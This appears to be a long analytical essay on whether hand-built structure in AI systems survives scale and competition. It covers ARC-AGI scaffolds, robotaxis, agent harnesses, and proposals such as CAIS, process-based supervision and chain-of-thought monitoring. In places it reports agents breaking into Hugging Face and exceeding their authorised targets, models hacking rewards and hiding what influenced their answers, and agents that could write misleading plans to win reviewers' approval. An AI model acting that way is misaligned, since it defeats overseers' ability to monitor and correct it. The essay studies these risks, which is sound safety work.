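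In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), independent researcher Johan Land describes the scaffold that led the verified leaderboard on 3 February 2026 with 72.9 per cent. It collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from three companies' models. Some answers come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture and some from code that the model writes. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind every answer, and each picks two. Land avoided a simple majority vote because models often make the same mistake on hard puzzles. On the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, his judges got seven more right than a vote would have.

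The scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9 per cent, but it cost about 20 times as much per puzzle (\$38.99 compared with \$1.90).

It also lasted less than two weeks. By 12 February an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July. Land had expected his method to score higher with stronger models, but he thought its lead over the best single model would probably shrink.

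This looks like a very fast case of the bitter lesson, except that Deep Think also searches at run time. Google says it explores several hypotheses in parallel before answering, much as Land's scaffold does, so part of the search may have moved from an outsider's program into Google's product. Parallel search alone can't explain the new score, because an earlier preview of Deep Think scored only 45.1 per cent, at \$77.16 per puzzle. Someone would have to run Land's scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol to find out whether it still helps, and it could add at most 7.5 points.

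Much of the scaffold is general search, but Land also tuned parts of it to the models he had. He tried nine ways of writing the grids as text, and a poor choice lowered performance by about a tenth. He distorted the pictures slightly because models seemed to read undistorted ones cell by cell instead of looking for shapes. A new model may not need either trick. Telling the models how to reason made the results worse, as did having them refine an early answer, because the answers became too similar.

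### ARC-AGI-3

The next benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize normally gives every model the same plain scaffold, called the Standard harness. In it, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. Because all four models used the same scaffold, these scores are better evidence that the models themselves improved than the ARC-AGI-2 scores are.

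ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second scaffold, the Provider Adapter. The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, explains why this matters. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act. The official scaffold deleted that reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages.

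OpenAI's engineers changed both settings. They kept the private reasoning, and they used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it had a reason to promote them, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra point the same way. These are Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

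| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is close to a matched comparison, because both columns use the same model and games. At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points and cut the run's cost from about \$26,000 to \$17,000. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two settings, though. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still added more than 60 points, so compaction or some other difference between the scaffolds may explain much of the gap.

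Both scaffolds are hand-built, but neither contains any knowledge of the games. The Standard harness is simpler and lets ARC Prize compare companies on equal terms, but it removes something OpenAI's models had in training. A plain scaffold is therefore not a neutral way to measure what a model can do alone.

Mixing up the two columns leads to bad comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Those figures came from different scaffolds, so the fair comparison for Sol's score is Astra's 62.7 per cent.

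Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, makes the still larger claim that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in its scaffold. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the score is comparable with the official 30.16 per cent only if both runs used the same games. If the result holds up, it would support the software engineer Addy Osmani's argument in *Agent Harness Engineering*, based on his own work, that a decent model in a great scaffold outperforms a great model in a bad one.

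ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG scaffold, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding paths, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols, plus a script that checked its predictions against what happened. People provided a place to run code, and Astra wrote everything specific to the game, much as it had when it won NetHack.

### Self-driving cars

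Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has replaced much of its hand-built structure with learning over more than 15 years. Its early cars used many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the company merged these into fewer, larger models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant, which is similar to Sutton's argument.

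Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its current system. One network combines input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle near a lane that is still clear. Another network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. Waymo can train these parts end to end, so that an error in the path leads to corrections in the earlier parts. But the system must also produce an explicit description of the objects and the road, which other programs can check.

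Waymo kept two other kinds of structure. Its cars use detailed premade maps as one source of information among others, so the maps are a structural prior that a new detour can override. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and rejects those that fail. This layer, which Waymo calls a hard backstop, is close to a hard restriction, but it also relies on AI and can misjudge a scene.

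Tesla went further in January 2024, when it released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes cited in 42HOW's *End-to-End*, this version replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city streets with one network trained on millions of video clips. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argues in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that such a network can learn subtle value judgments. For instance, it is hard to write a rule for when to swerve into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle, but human drivers provide plenty of examples.

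Wayve, a London company, has relied on learned driving since it started in 2017. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups it with Tesla and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios, without giving figures, that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also favour the company with the most driverless miles.

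Waymo and Tesla both replaced hand-written driving knowledge with large trained networks. They disagree mainly about whether the car also needs lidar, detailed maps and an independent check on its plans.

### What crash records can show

Waymo says that its cars have had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. Tesla's early record looks much worse. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. That is four times the human rate if people have one minor collision every 229,000 miles, as Tesla estimates, and more than eight times if they have one crash every 500,000 miles, as US regulators estimate.

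Neither baseline is a good match, because people often don't report minor scrapes, while robotaxi companies have to report many of them. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* found 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis in a federal database by autumn 2026. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Four involved the Cybercab, Tesla's new purpose-built robotaxi, and in two of those another vehicle hit the Cybercab. Four more Cybercabs crashed with test drivers on board, one of them at 53 mph, but Tesla redacted the descriptions, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

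Tesla reports no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, not counting miles with a safety monitor on board. When an event hasn't happened in $n$ miles, statisticians often use $3/n$ as a rough upper limit on its true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that gives

$$\frac{3}{3.11 \text{ million miles}} \approx 1 \text{ injury per million miles}$$

So Tesla's record is consistent with an injury rate anywhere from zero to about one per million miles. Those miles were also mostly driven slowly in small areas, which is easier than average human driving. Another article in Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of MIT, who thinks nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

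Waymo has driven far more, but in November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. It also recalled its software for intersections where a person directs traffic, after a car followed an officer's directions and then had a collision when something briefly blocked the officer.

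The same month, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed a fault that let its cars pass school buses with flashing red lights. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The school bus incidents raise doubts about hand-written checks. "Stay stopped while the red lights flash" is a simple traffic rule, and Waymo says that its validation layer checks plans against traffic laws. Yet some cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Such a check only works if the car has correctly detected and interpreted its surroundings, and the public reports don't establish whether the layer lacked the rule, misread the scene or allowed the manoeuvre for another reason.

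These records can't show whether Waymo's structure makes its cars safer, because Waymo and Tesla use different sensors, drive on different roads and have very different amounts of experience. A better test would replay the same trips in simulation with the validation layer on and off, and count the crashes the layer prevents and the needless stops it causes. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could probably run that test, but its two posts don't report such a result.

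### Figure's humanoid robot

The robotics company Figure made a claim much like Tesla's about the code that keeps its humanoid robot balanced. *Introducing Helix 02* says that System 0, a network with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. System 0 learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

Figure kept the layers above this network. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and decides what to do next. System 1 turns that decision, along with input from cameras, touch sensors and joints, into target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 then moves the joints towards those targets 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot upright. The designers no longer specified how the robot should balance, but they still decided how to divide the work among the layers and how fast each should run.

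All of this is self-reported. Figure's main evidence is a video in which the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. The Decoder notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. The number of attempts matters a lot because a video needs only one success. If the actions were independent and the robot couldn't recover from a mistake, it would need a 98.9 per cent success rate on each action to finish half the time. At 93 per cent, it would finish about once in 84 attempts.

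The number of deleted lines is also weak evidence of how much the code contributed. Stockfish's developers measured what their old evaluation function still contributed before deleting it, but Figure and Tesla published no comparable measurement.

### What Anthropic removed from its scaffolds

Builders of software agents have given more detailed accounts of what they removed and why. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described how he simplified a scaffold for building complete applications. His premise is that every part of a scaffold encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that these assumptions can become outdated.

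An earlier version of the scaffold used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to rush to finish when it thought it was running out of context. Anthropic's engineers therefore had the scaffold periodically clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so Anthropic dropped the resets and let compaction handle long sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

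With Opus 4.5, the scaffold had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. Building a program that makes retro video games cost over 20 times as much with this version as with a single agent, but the resulting game worked, while the single agent's game didn't respond to any input.

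He first tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting it back radically, but he couldn't match the old results or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. When Opus 4.6 came out, he dropped the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. The evaluator now checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint, and it still caught gaps in a music program, such as a record button that didn't record.

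His account is careful and he read the logs, but it isn't a matched comparison. He changed the model and the scaffold at about the same time, asked for different applications and judged much of the quality himself. His experience agrees with the controlled tests, in which a strong model in one long session matched or beat most elaborate scaffolds. He doesn't expect scaffolds to disappear, because better models also make harder tasks possible, and those may need new kinds of scaffolding.

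### What builders keep

Some parts of a system supply competence that the model lacks. Others give it access to information or tools, check its work, or limit what it can do. Sorting the examples this way gives a fairly clear pattern:

| Part | Main purpose | What the builder did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's separate detectors | Competence | Merged them into larger models |
| Tesla's code for city driving | Competence | Replaced it with a network |
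| Figure's balance code | Competence | Replaced it with a network |
| Anthropic's context resets | Competence | Removed them |
| Anthropic's sprints | Competence | Removed them |
| Anthropic's planner | Competence | Kept it |
| Waymo's maps | Access | Kept them |
| OpenAI's retained reasoning | Access | Kept it |
| Anthropic's session log | Access and checks | Kept it |
| Anthropic's evaluator | Checks | Kept it, but used it less |
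| Waymo's validation layer | Checks and limits | Kept it |
| Anthropic's store for passwords | Limits | Kept it |

Builders removed or replaced five of the six parts that mainly supplied competence and none of the others. The sample is small, though, and includes only what companies chose to write about. Tesla does without the maps and lidar that Waymo considers essential, so builders don't always keep parts that provide access. Builders may also keep a part because they are cautious or used to it.

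The reasons builders give are more informative than the count. Anthropic's session log permanently records everything that happens in a run and is stored outside the model's context. If a summary leaves out something the model later needs, the model can look it up in the log. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy can continue from the last entry. Anthropic's engineers designed it this way because they couldn't predict how future models would need to manage their context.

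The engineers give a different argument for keeping passwords and access tokens away from Claude. At first, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as these credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into a web page or file could try to get Claude to reveal the credentials. The engineers moved them out of reach rather than give Claude a token with narrow permissions, which would have relied on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token. They expected better models to make that assumption false. Now, when Claude uses an outside service, a separate program fetches the token and makes the call, so Claude never sees the token.

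A better model made the context resets unnecessary, but better models make this barrier more useful because they could do more with a stolen token. The barrier also leaves Claude free to decide how to do the work, so it is less likely than a workflow to hold back a better model.

Training might still make some limits seem unnecessary. After its agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's own test is a weak reason to give an agent the password to a live database, especially when an attacker may have written some of what the agent reads.

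## The case for and against structure as an alignment lever

Keeping a password away from an agent blocks one kind of harm, but some researchers hope structure can do much more. They want to build advanced AI from limited parts that work in human-readable steps, so that people can inspect how a system reaches its decisions and restrict what it can do. Their proposals differ mainly in where they put the structure.

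### Four proposals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines advanced AI as a large collection of services instead of a single agent with goals of its own. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or predicting whether people would approve of a plan. Some services develop new services, so the collection can eventually cover any task. Drexler presents this both as a description of how companies already develop AI and as advice to continue. He accepts that the neural networks inside the services may stay opaque. His safeguards apply at the boundaries between services, where designers can limit each service's information, memory and computing power. They can also monitor which services a project calls on. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for cooking and delivery, so a call to one for making nerve poisons should set off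 a warning.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, researchers at the non-profit Ought, would structure a system by dividing its work into steps. *The spectrum* (2022) calls a system outcome-based if training adjusts all its parts to raise a final score. In a process-based system, people understand each step and train it separately, on demonstrations or feedback for that step. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, such a system might clarify the question, search for studies, keep only randomised trials on similar people, and summarise what remains. Stuhlmüller and Byun think process-based systems work better for questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades, because nobody can collect the final scores in time to train on them. They also think these systems are safer, since training that doesn't use final scores gives a system no incentive to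 game them.

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, a 2023 paper by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes a similar case for scaffolds. The agents it describes keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file, and the scaffold feeds these to a language model whenever the agent has to decide what to do. People can read the plans and state the goal in words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with an experiment in which researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red toy brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent given the instruction in English would not treat flipping the brick as stacking it.

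Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building AI that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It has no goals to pursue in the world. Its predictions could still influence events, as an election forecast might, so people could ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. It could help scientists directly, or serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

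### The argument from competition

Critics reply that careful designs will lose to less careful ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. The system is safe because of its structure.
2. The structure makes the system perform worse at large scale than rivals without it.
3. Developers who compete with one another drop whatever makes their systems perform worse.

If all three are true, the leading systems will lack the structure and the safety it provides. The bitter lesson is the main reason to believe the premise about performance.

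The essayist Gwern made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information, as a map program does when it suggests a route, and leaves them to act on it. Gwern expects agents to win economically because people want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a substitute for that. Waiting for a person also slows a system down. If human checks take up half the time of every decision in a trading system, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

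Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next, and these choices improve its answers. The essay includes a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is.

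Tools have turned into agents since then, much as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the same explanation, that AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. This counts against the hope that companies will sell only a Scientist AI. It is less of a problem for the other proposals, which allow agents with bounded tasks or readable steps.

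### Whether the structure makes a system safe

Drexler's safeguards work best if parts with limited abilities stay limited. He expected them to, because developers who pay for computation won't pay for abilities that a task doesn't need. He thought an efficient translation system, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. But developers have since found it cheaper to train one general model on huge amounts of data and adapt it to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after his report, criticises the report for neglecting these foundation models.

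A language model that translates contracts may also know how to write malware, so assigning it a narrow task no longer limits what it knows. Designers can still limit which tools and data each copy of the model can reach. Drexler updated his framework to cover language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still treats general intelligence as something a flexible system of services can have. In his original report, he also warned that interacting services might produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

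A system can also have clearly labelled parts without anyone understanding what the parts do. Ought's example is MuZero, a game-playing program with three networks. One represents the current position, another predicts how a move changes it, and a third suggests moves and estimates who is winning. But DeepMind trained the networks together to choose good moves, so the numbers they exchange need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a position.

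Readable plans help only if the agent acts on them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect it to, because the scaffold doesn't tell the language model that its answers control an agent, so the model has no reason to slant them. The model's weights also don't change while the agent runs, so to follow a secret plan over many calls, the model would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

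These assumptions suited the agents of 2023 better than those of 2026. Companies now train models to work as agents, so a model can learn a good deal about the scaffolds it will run in, even if its weights stay fixed during each task. In a study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, language models justified their answers without mentioning the hint in the prompt that had swayed them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody would give a language agent a slanted prompt, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake when they tested it. But an agent that reads web pages and email takes in text from strangers, some of whom will want to slant its answers.

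Their estimate of the benefit shows how much depends on honest plans. They start from a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), if someone builds it. He multiplies the probability that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI (0.4), that some systems then meet situations which lead them to seek power (0.65), that this goes as far as permanently disempowering humanity (0.4), and that the result is an existential catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10 per cent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents lower the first three numbers. Their more cautious version gives

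$$0.2 \times 0.49 \times 0.2 \times 0.95 \approx 0.019$$

and their bolder one gives 0.0005. They chose the size of these reductions by judgement, to illustrate the argument. They lower the third number because people can detect and disable an agent whose written plans are dangerous. If the written plans aren't the real ones, that number goes back to 0.4, and the cautious estimate doubles to about 3.7 per cent.

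Bengio and colleagues make the bolder claim that a Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computation. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception when trained with more computation. But any real system would only approximate the best solution, and it would take experiments to find out how large its errors would be at a given scale.

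Even correct probabilities leave a guardrail's designer with a hard choice. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, all just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious harm within ten days is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

So the limit has to depend on how much the agent does. A company that runs a million copies of an agent would need a far stricter limit than a company that runs one, and its guardrail would have to estimate much smaller probabilities accurately.

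### How much performance the structure costs

Evidence from software agents suggests that the alignment tax depends on what the structure does. Strong models working in one long session matched or beat most scaffolds that prescribed how to organise the work, which counts against process-based systems with a fixed list of steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun partly anticipated this, since they wanted the system itself to break tasks into steps where possible. Limits on what an agent can access seem to reduce performance less, because they leave the agent free to organise its work.

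A safe design that needs more computation can stay fairly close to its rivals. Suppose it needs three times as much computation as an unrestricted design to perform equally well. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grows about five times a year. If both developers' budgets grow at that rate, the safe design reaches each level of performance later by

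$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 5} \approx 0.68 \text{ years}$$

which is about eight months. This lag stays the same for as long as the growth continues. If computation only doubled every year, the same threefold cost would mean a lag of 19 months.

The lag keeps growing if the structure imposes a ceiling. If a safe design can never do better than an unrestricted one did in 2026, it will be two years behind in 2028 and ten years behind in 2036, however much its developer spends. The lag can also grow with scale when there is no ceiling. Suppose the two designs start level, and each tenfold improvement in the unrestricted design's effective computation then comes with only a $10^{0.8}$-fold improvement in the safe one's. The safe design then falls behind by a fifth of a year every year.

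| Cost of the safe design | Lag after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the computation | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| A cost that grows with scale, as above | 2 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| A ceiling | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |

In the first year, the design with the constant penalty trails by more than the one whose penalty grows with scale. A developer who compared the two early could easily choose the wrong one.

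Some kinds of structure increase the computation an agent needs by a roughly constant factor. If a guardrail model is as large as the agent it checks, each action needs about twice the computation, whatever the size of the two models. Human approval is more like a limit on how fast the work can be done. If an agent works for nine hours and a person then reviews the result for an hour, the review adds 11 per cent to the time. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the person doesn't, the work takes 54 minutes and the review still takes an hour. The review now more than doubles the total time, and further improvements to the agent can save at most 54 minutes. AI tools that speed up the reviewer would help, but people would then have to trust those tools.

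Even a constant lag of eight months may be more than a company will accept. On ARC-AGI-3, a single new model raised the best score in the Standard harness from 30 to 63 per cent. Customers choosing between two models that far apart may not wait for the safer one to catch up.

### Whether developers drop what costs them

Drexler thinks developers have little reason to give up his kind of structure. Customers pay for services, and a company can test, replace and reuse separate components more easily than parts of a single opaque agent. He concludes that general agents "offer no compelling value". Yet he expects people to build them unless someone actively prevents it, because so many dream of achieving AGI. He is particularly worried about agents with open-ended goals such as making as much money as possible, though an agent with that goal would have obvious value to its owner.

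Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to spread because they are capable and easy to instruct, and because governments, companies and consumers prefer explainable systems. They conceded that investment would shift to agents trained by reinforcement learning if those performed better. A reader of the online version asked whether their approach was too slow to compete, and pointed out that a somewhat similar earlier scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano had needed burdensome protections for its underlying model.

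Both the forecast and the concession were partly right. Language agents spread, but developers then used reinforcement learning to train the models inside them, so the agents lacked the conditions that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had relied on to make them safe.

Competing developers still keep some structure that reduces performance. Companies say they have mostly kept checks and limits on access, as Waymo did with its validation layer despite competition from Tesla.

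A company has a selfish reason to keep a safeguard when the accidents it prevents would cost the company more than the safeguard does. Suppose a safeguard costs \$2 million a year and removes a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that would do \$1 billion of damage. It prevents an average of \$10 million of damage a year, well above its cost. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard saves it \$1 million a year, and the company would make more money without it. Competition is therefore most dangerous to safeguards that mainly protect other people, and existential catastrophe is the extreme case because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

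### Abandoned structure and overridden structure

Structure can fail as an alignment lever because developers abandon it. For example, a company might require its coding agent to write a plan before changing any files, so that a reviewer can object, and later delete that step to save time. Structure can also fail while it is still in place, if training overrides the tendency it was supposed to instil.

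If the company instead keeps the step but trains the agent on how many tasks it finishes, training may undermine the step. The agent finishes more tasks when reviewers approve its plans quickly, so training may favour plans that look harmless over plans that describe what the agent will do. This could happen even though the scaffold is unchanged and the reviewer still gets a plan every time.

Ought describes how this could happen gradually. A team starts with meaningful steps, measures the system's overall performance, and then trains every step end to end to improve that measure. Performance improves, but the separate steps become harder to interpret. Stuhlmüller and Byun call outcome-based training an "attractor" because it can almost always improve a team's chosen score. Strengthening the original tendency may not help for long, since steady contrary evidence quickly overrides even a very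 strong prior.

A process-based system might be able to defend itself against changes that raise the overall score at the expense of its structure. One part of the system would check each such proposal and reject any that left a component without a clear role. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this protects only systems that are already process-based, and that it requires a fairly sharp line between components with a clear role and those without.

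It is easier to notice that a company has removed a planning step than that training has overridden it. An outsider can often learn of a removal, perhaps from the company's release notes. Detecting an override requires comparing the agent's plans with what it later does, over many tasks and in situations where the agent has something to gain from a misleading plan. Measuring whether an agent's readable reasoning reflects its decisions is a research problem in itself.

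Developers can prevent some overriding by rewarding each step only for whether an overseer approves of it in advance, regardless of the outcome. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, this idea is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Training on approval may impose a ceiling, however, because the system can't learn from results that surprise its overseer. In one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, live commentators thought its 37th move was a mistake, but the move turned out to be pivotal. A program that learned only from the approval of Go experts might never have played it. Better tools for overseers would raise the ceiling, but the tools would have to improve as fast as the systems do.

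### Replies to the argument

One reply is that some structure is useful enough that companies would keep it even if they gave no thought to catastrophic risk. Separate parts helped TiPToP's designers find its faults, and Anthropic's session log lets an agent resume its work after a crash. But companies would keep only as much structure as they need for ordinary reliability, which may not be enough to catch an agent that hides what it is doing. Structure also takes work to maintain, so developers may delete it once it stops improving performance, as Stockfish's developers did with its old evaluation function.

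Governments could also require every developer to use the structure, so that nobody gains an advantage by dropping it. Ought suggests that future norms and laws, perhaps similar to existing ones on algorithmic transparency, could support process-based systems. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always remain.

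The pressure to break a rule requiring structure depends on whether the rule makes agents less efficient or caps what they can do. If it makes everyone use three times as much computation, a developer who breaks it gains a lead of about eight months. If it caps what agents can do, the reward for breaking it grows every year, and so does the benefit that developers who comply, and their customers, must forgo. Developers can also follow a rule without achieving its purpose. An inspector can easily check that an agent writes plans, but it is much harder to check that the plans are honest.

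Rules might not need to cover every system. Stuhlmüller and Byun think the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based around the time AI transforms the economy. They also expect that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will switch to process-based designs for the most important uses, provided those designs are good enough by then. That expectation depends on people noticing the trouble and being able to recover from it, but a system that games its measurements may cause trouble that doesn't appear in them.

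Another reply is that designers can use hard restrictions, which training can't override. But designers can block only the routes they think of, and a more capable agent may find others. Restrictions on an AI system's own actions also don't limit what people do with its answers. As Gwern points out, a map program controls no traffic lights or cars, yet it can make a neighbourhood's traffic worse because so many drivers follow its directions. A company under pressure can also abandon the restrictions.

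Finally, someone must still specify the objective, even if the agent learns everything else. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton suggested rewards that combine measurements of the world with feedback from users. A fitness agent's reward, for example, might be based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that agents with such rewards would be indifferent to people's welfare except where it affected the reward, and that designing a better reward is an unsolved technical problem.

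Byrnes's point shows that scale doesn't remove the need for human design, but it does little to support hand-built structure. Rewards fall outside the definition of such structure, and agents could lose every module and readable plan and still need a good reward. His point also weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that language agents bypass the problem of writing rewards. People can give such an agent its goal in English, but the model that interprets it may have learned partly from human ratings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention evidence that this kind of training makes models adjust their answers to the user's expected views. An agent built on such a model could have a clear goal in its file and still write its plans to please whoever reads them.

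An agent that reliably pursues the goal in its file will also do so when a criminal wrote that goal. The philosopher Yum argues on these grounds that alignment work probably makes the world less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the case for language agents was only ever about the risk of losing control of AI. Limits on access could reduce misuse too, as long as the person setting them isn't the one who wants to misuse the agent.

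## Tests of whether safety-relevant structure survives training and scale

Critics who expect competition to strip safe structure out of AI systems rely on three premises. Experiments can test parts of these premises by checking whether a safe feature still works in a larger model, or after further training for another goal. Several groups have measured this for readable reasoning.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

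Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this text and flag anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action or have a person review it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons this can work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A transformer can do only so many steps in a row in a single pass, so on a hard enough task it has to write down its intermediate results and read them back. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it.

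The need to write is close to a hard restriction, because training doesn't add layers to a model. But this need only forces the model to write something. The model's use of ordinary language comes from learning from human text and is only a structural prior.

Monitoring also depends on what developers reward. If they reward only the final answer, the reasoning can still contain things that training discourages in answers. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploited flaws in their rewards, their reasoning often showed it, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

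They describe four developments that could make reasoning harder to read:

- Much more reinforcement learning on final answers could let the wording drift away from ordinary language, since nothing in the reward keeps it readable.
- Developers could reward the reasoning itself for being short or inoffensive, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.
- Training on the final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights often produce both.
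- A new architecture could let models reason at length without writing anything down.

The last of these would remove the hard restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of "looped" transformers in GPT-6 Astra alarmed several AI safety experts. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps before it writes a word. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further.

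Rewarding the reasoning directly is a problem for process-based systems because Ought wanted to train each step on demonstrations or feedback. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether such training might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of monitorability. They advise developers to measure monitorability during training and, if it falls, to consider going back to an earlier version of the model.

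### Larger models and their written steps

A larger model might do more of its reasoning internally, so that its written steps matter less to its answers. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law* (Xin, 2026) tests this with a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model has to track a series of swaps. The model writes the contents of every box after each swap. Xin replaced one of these written steps with a wrong one, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer followed from the error, which would show that the model was relying on what it had written.

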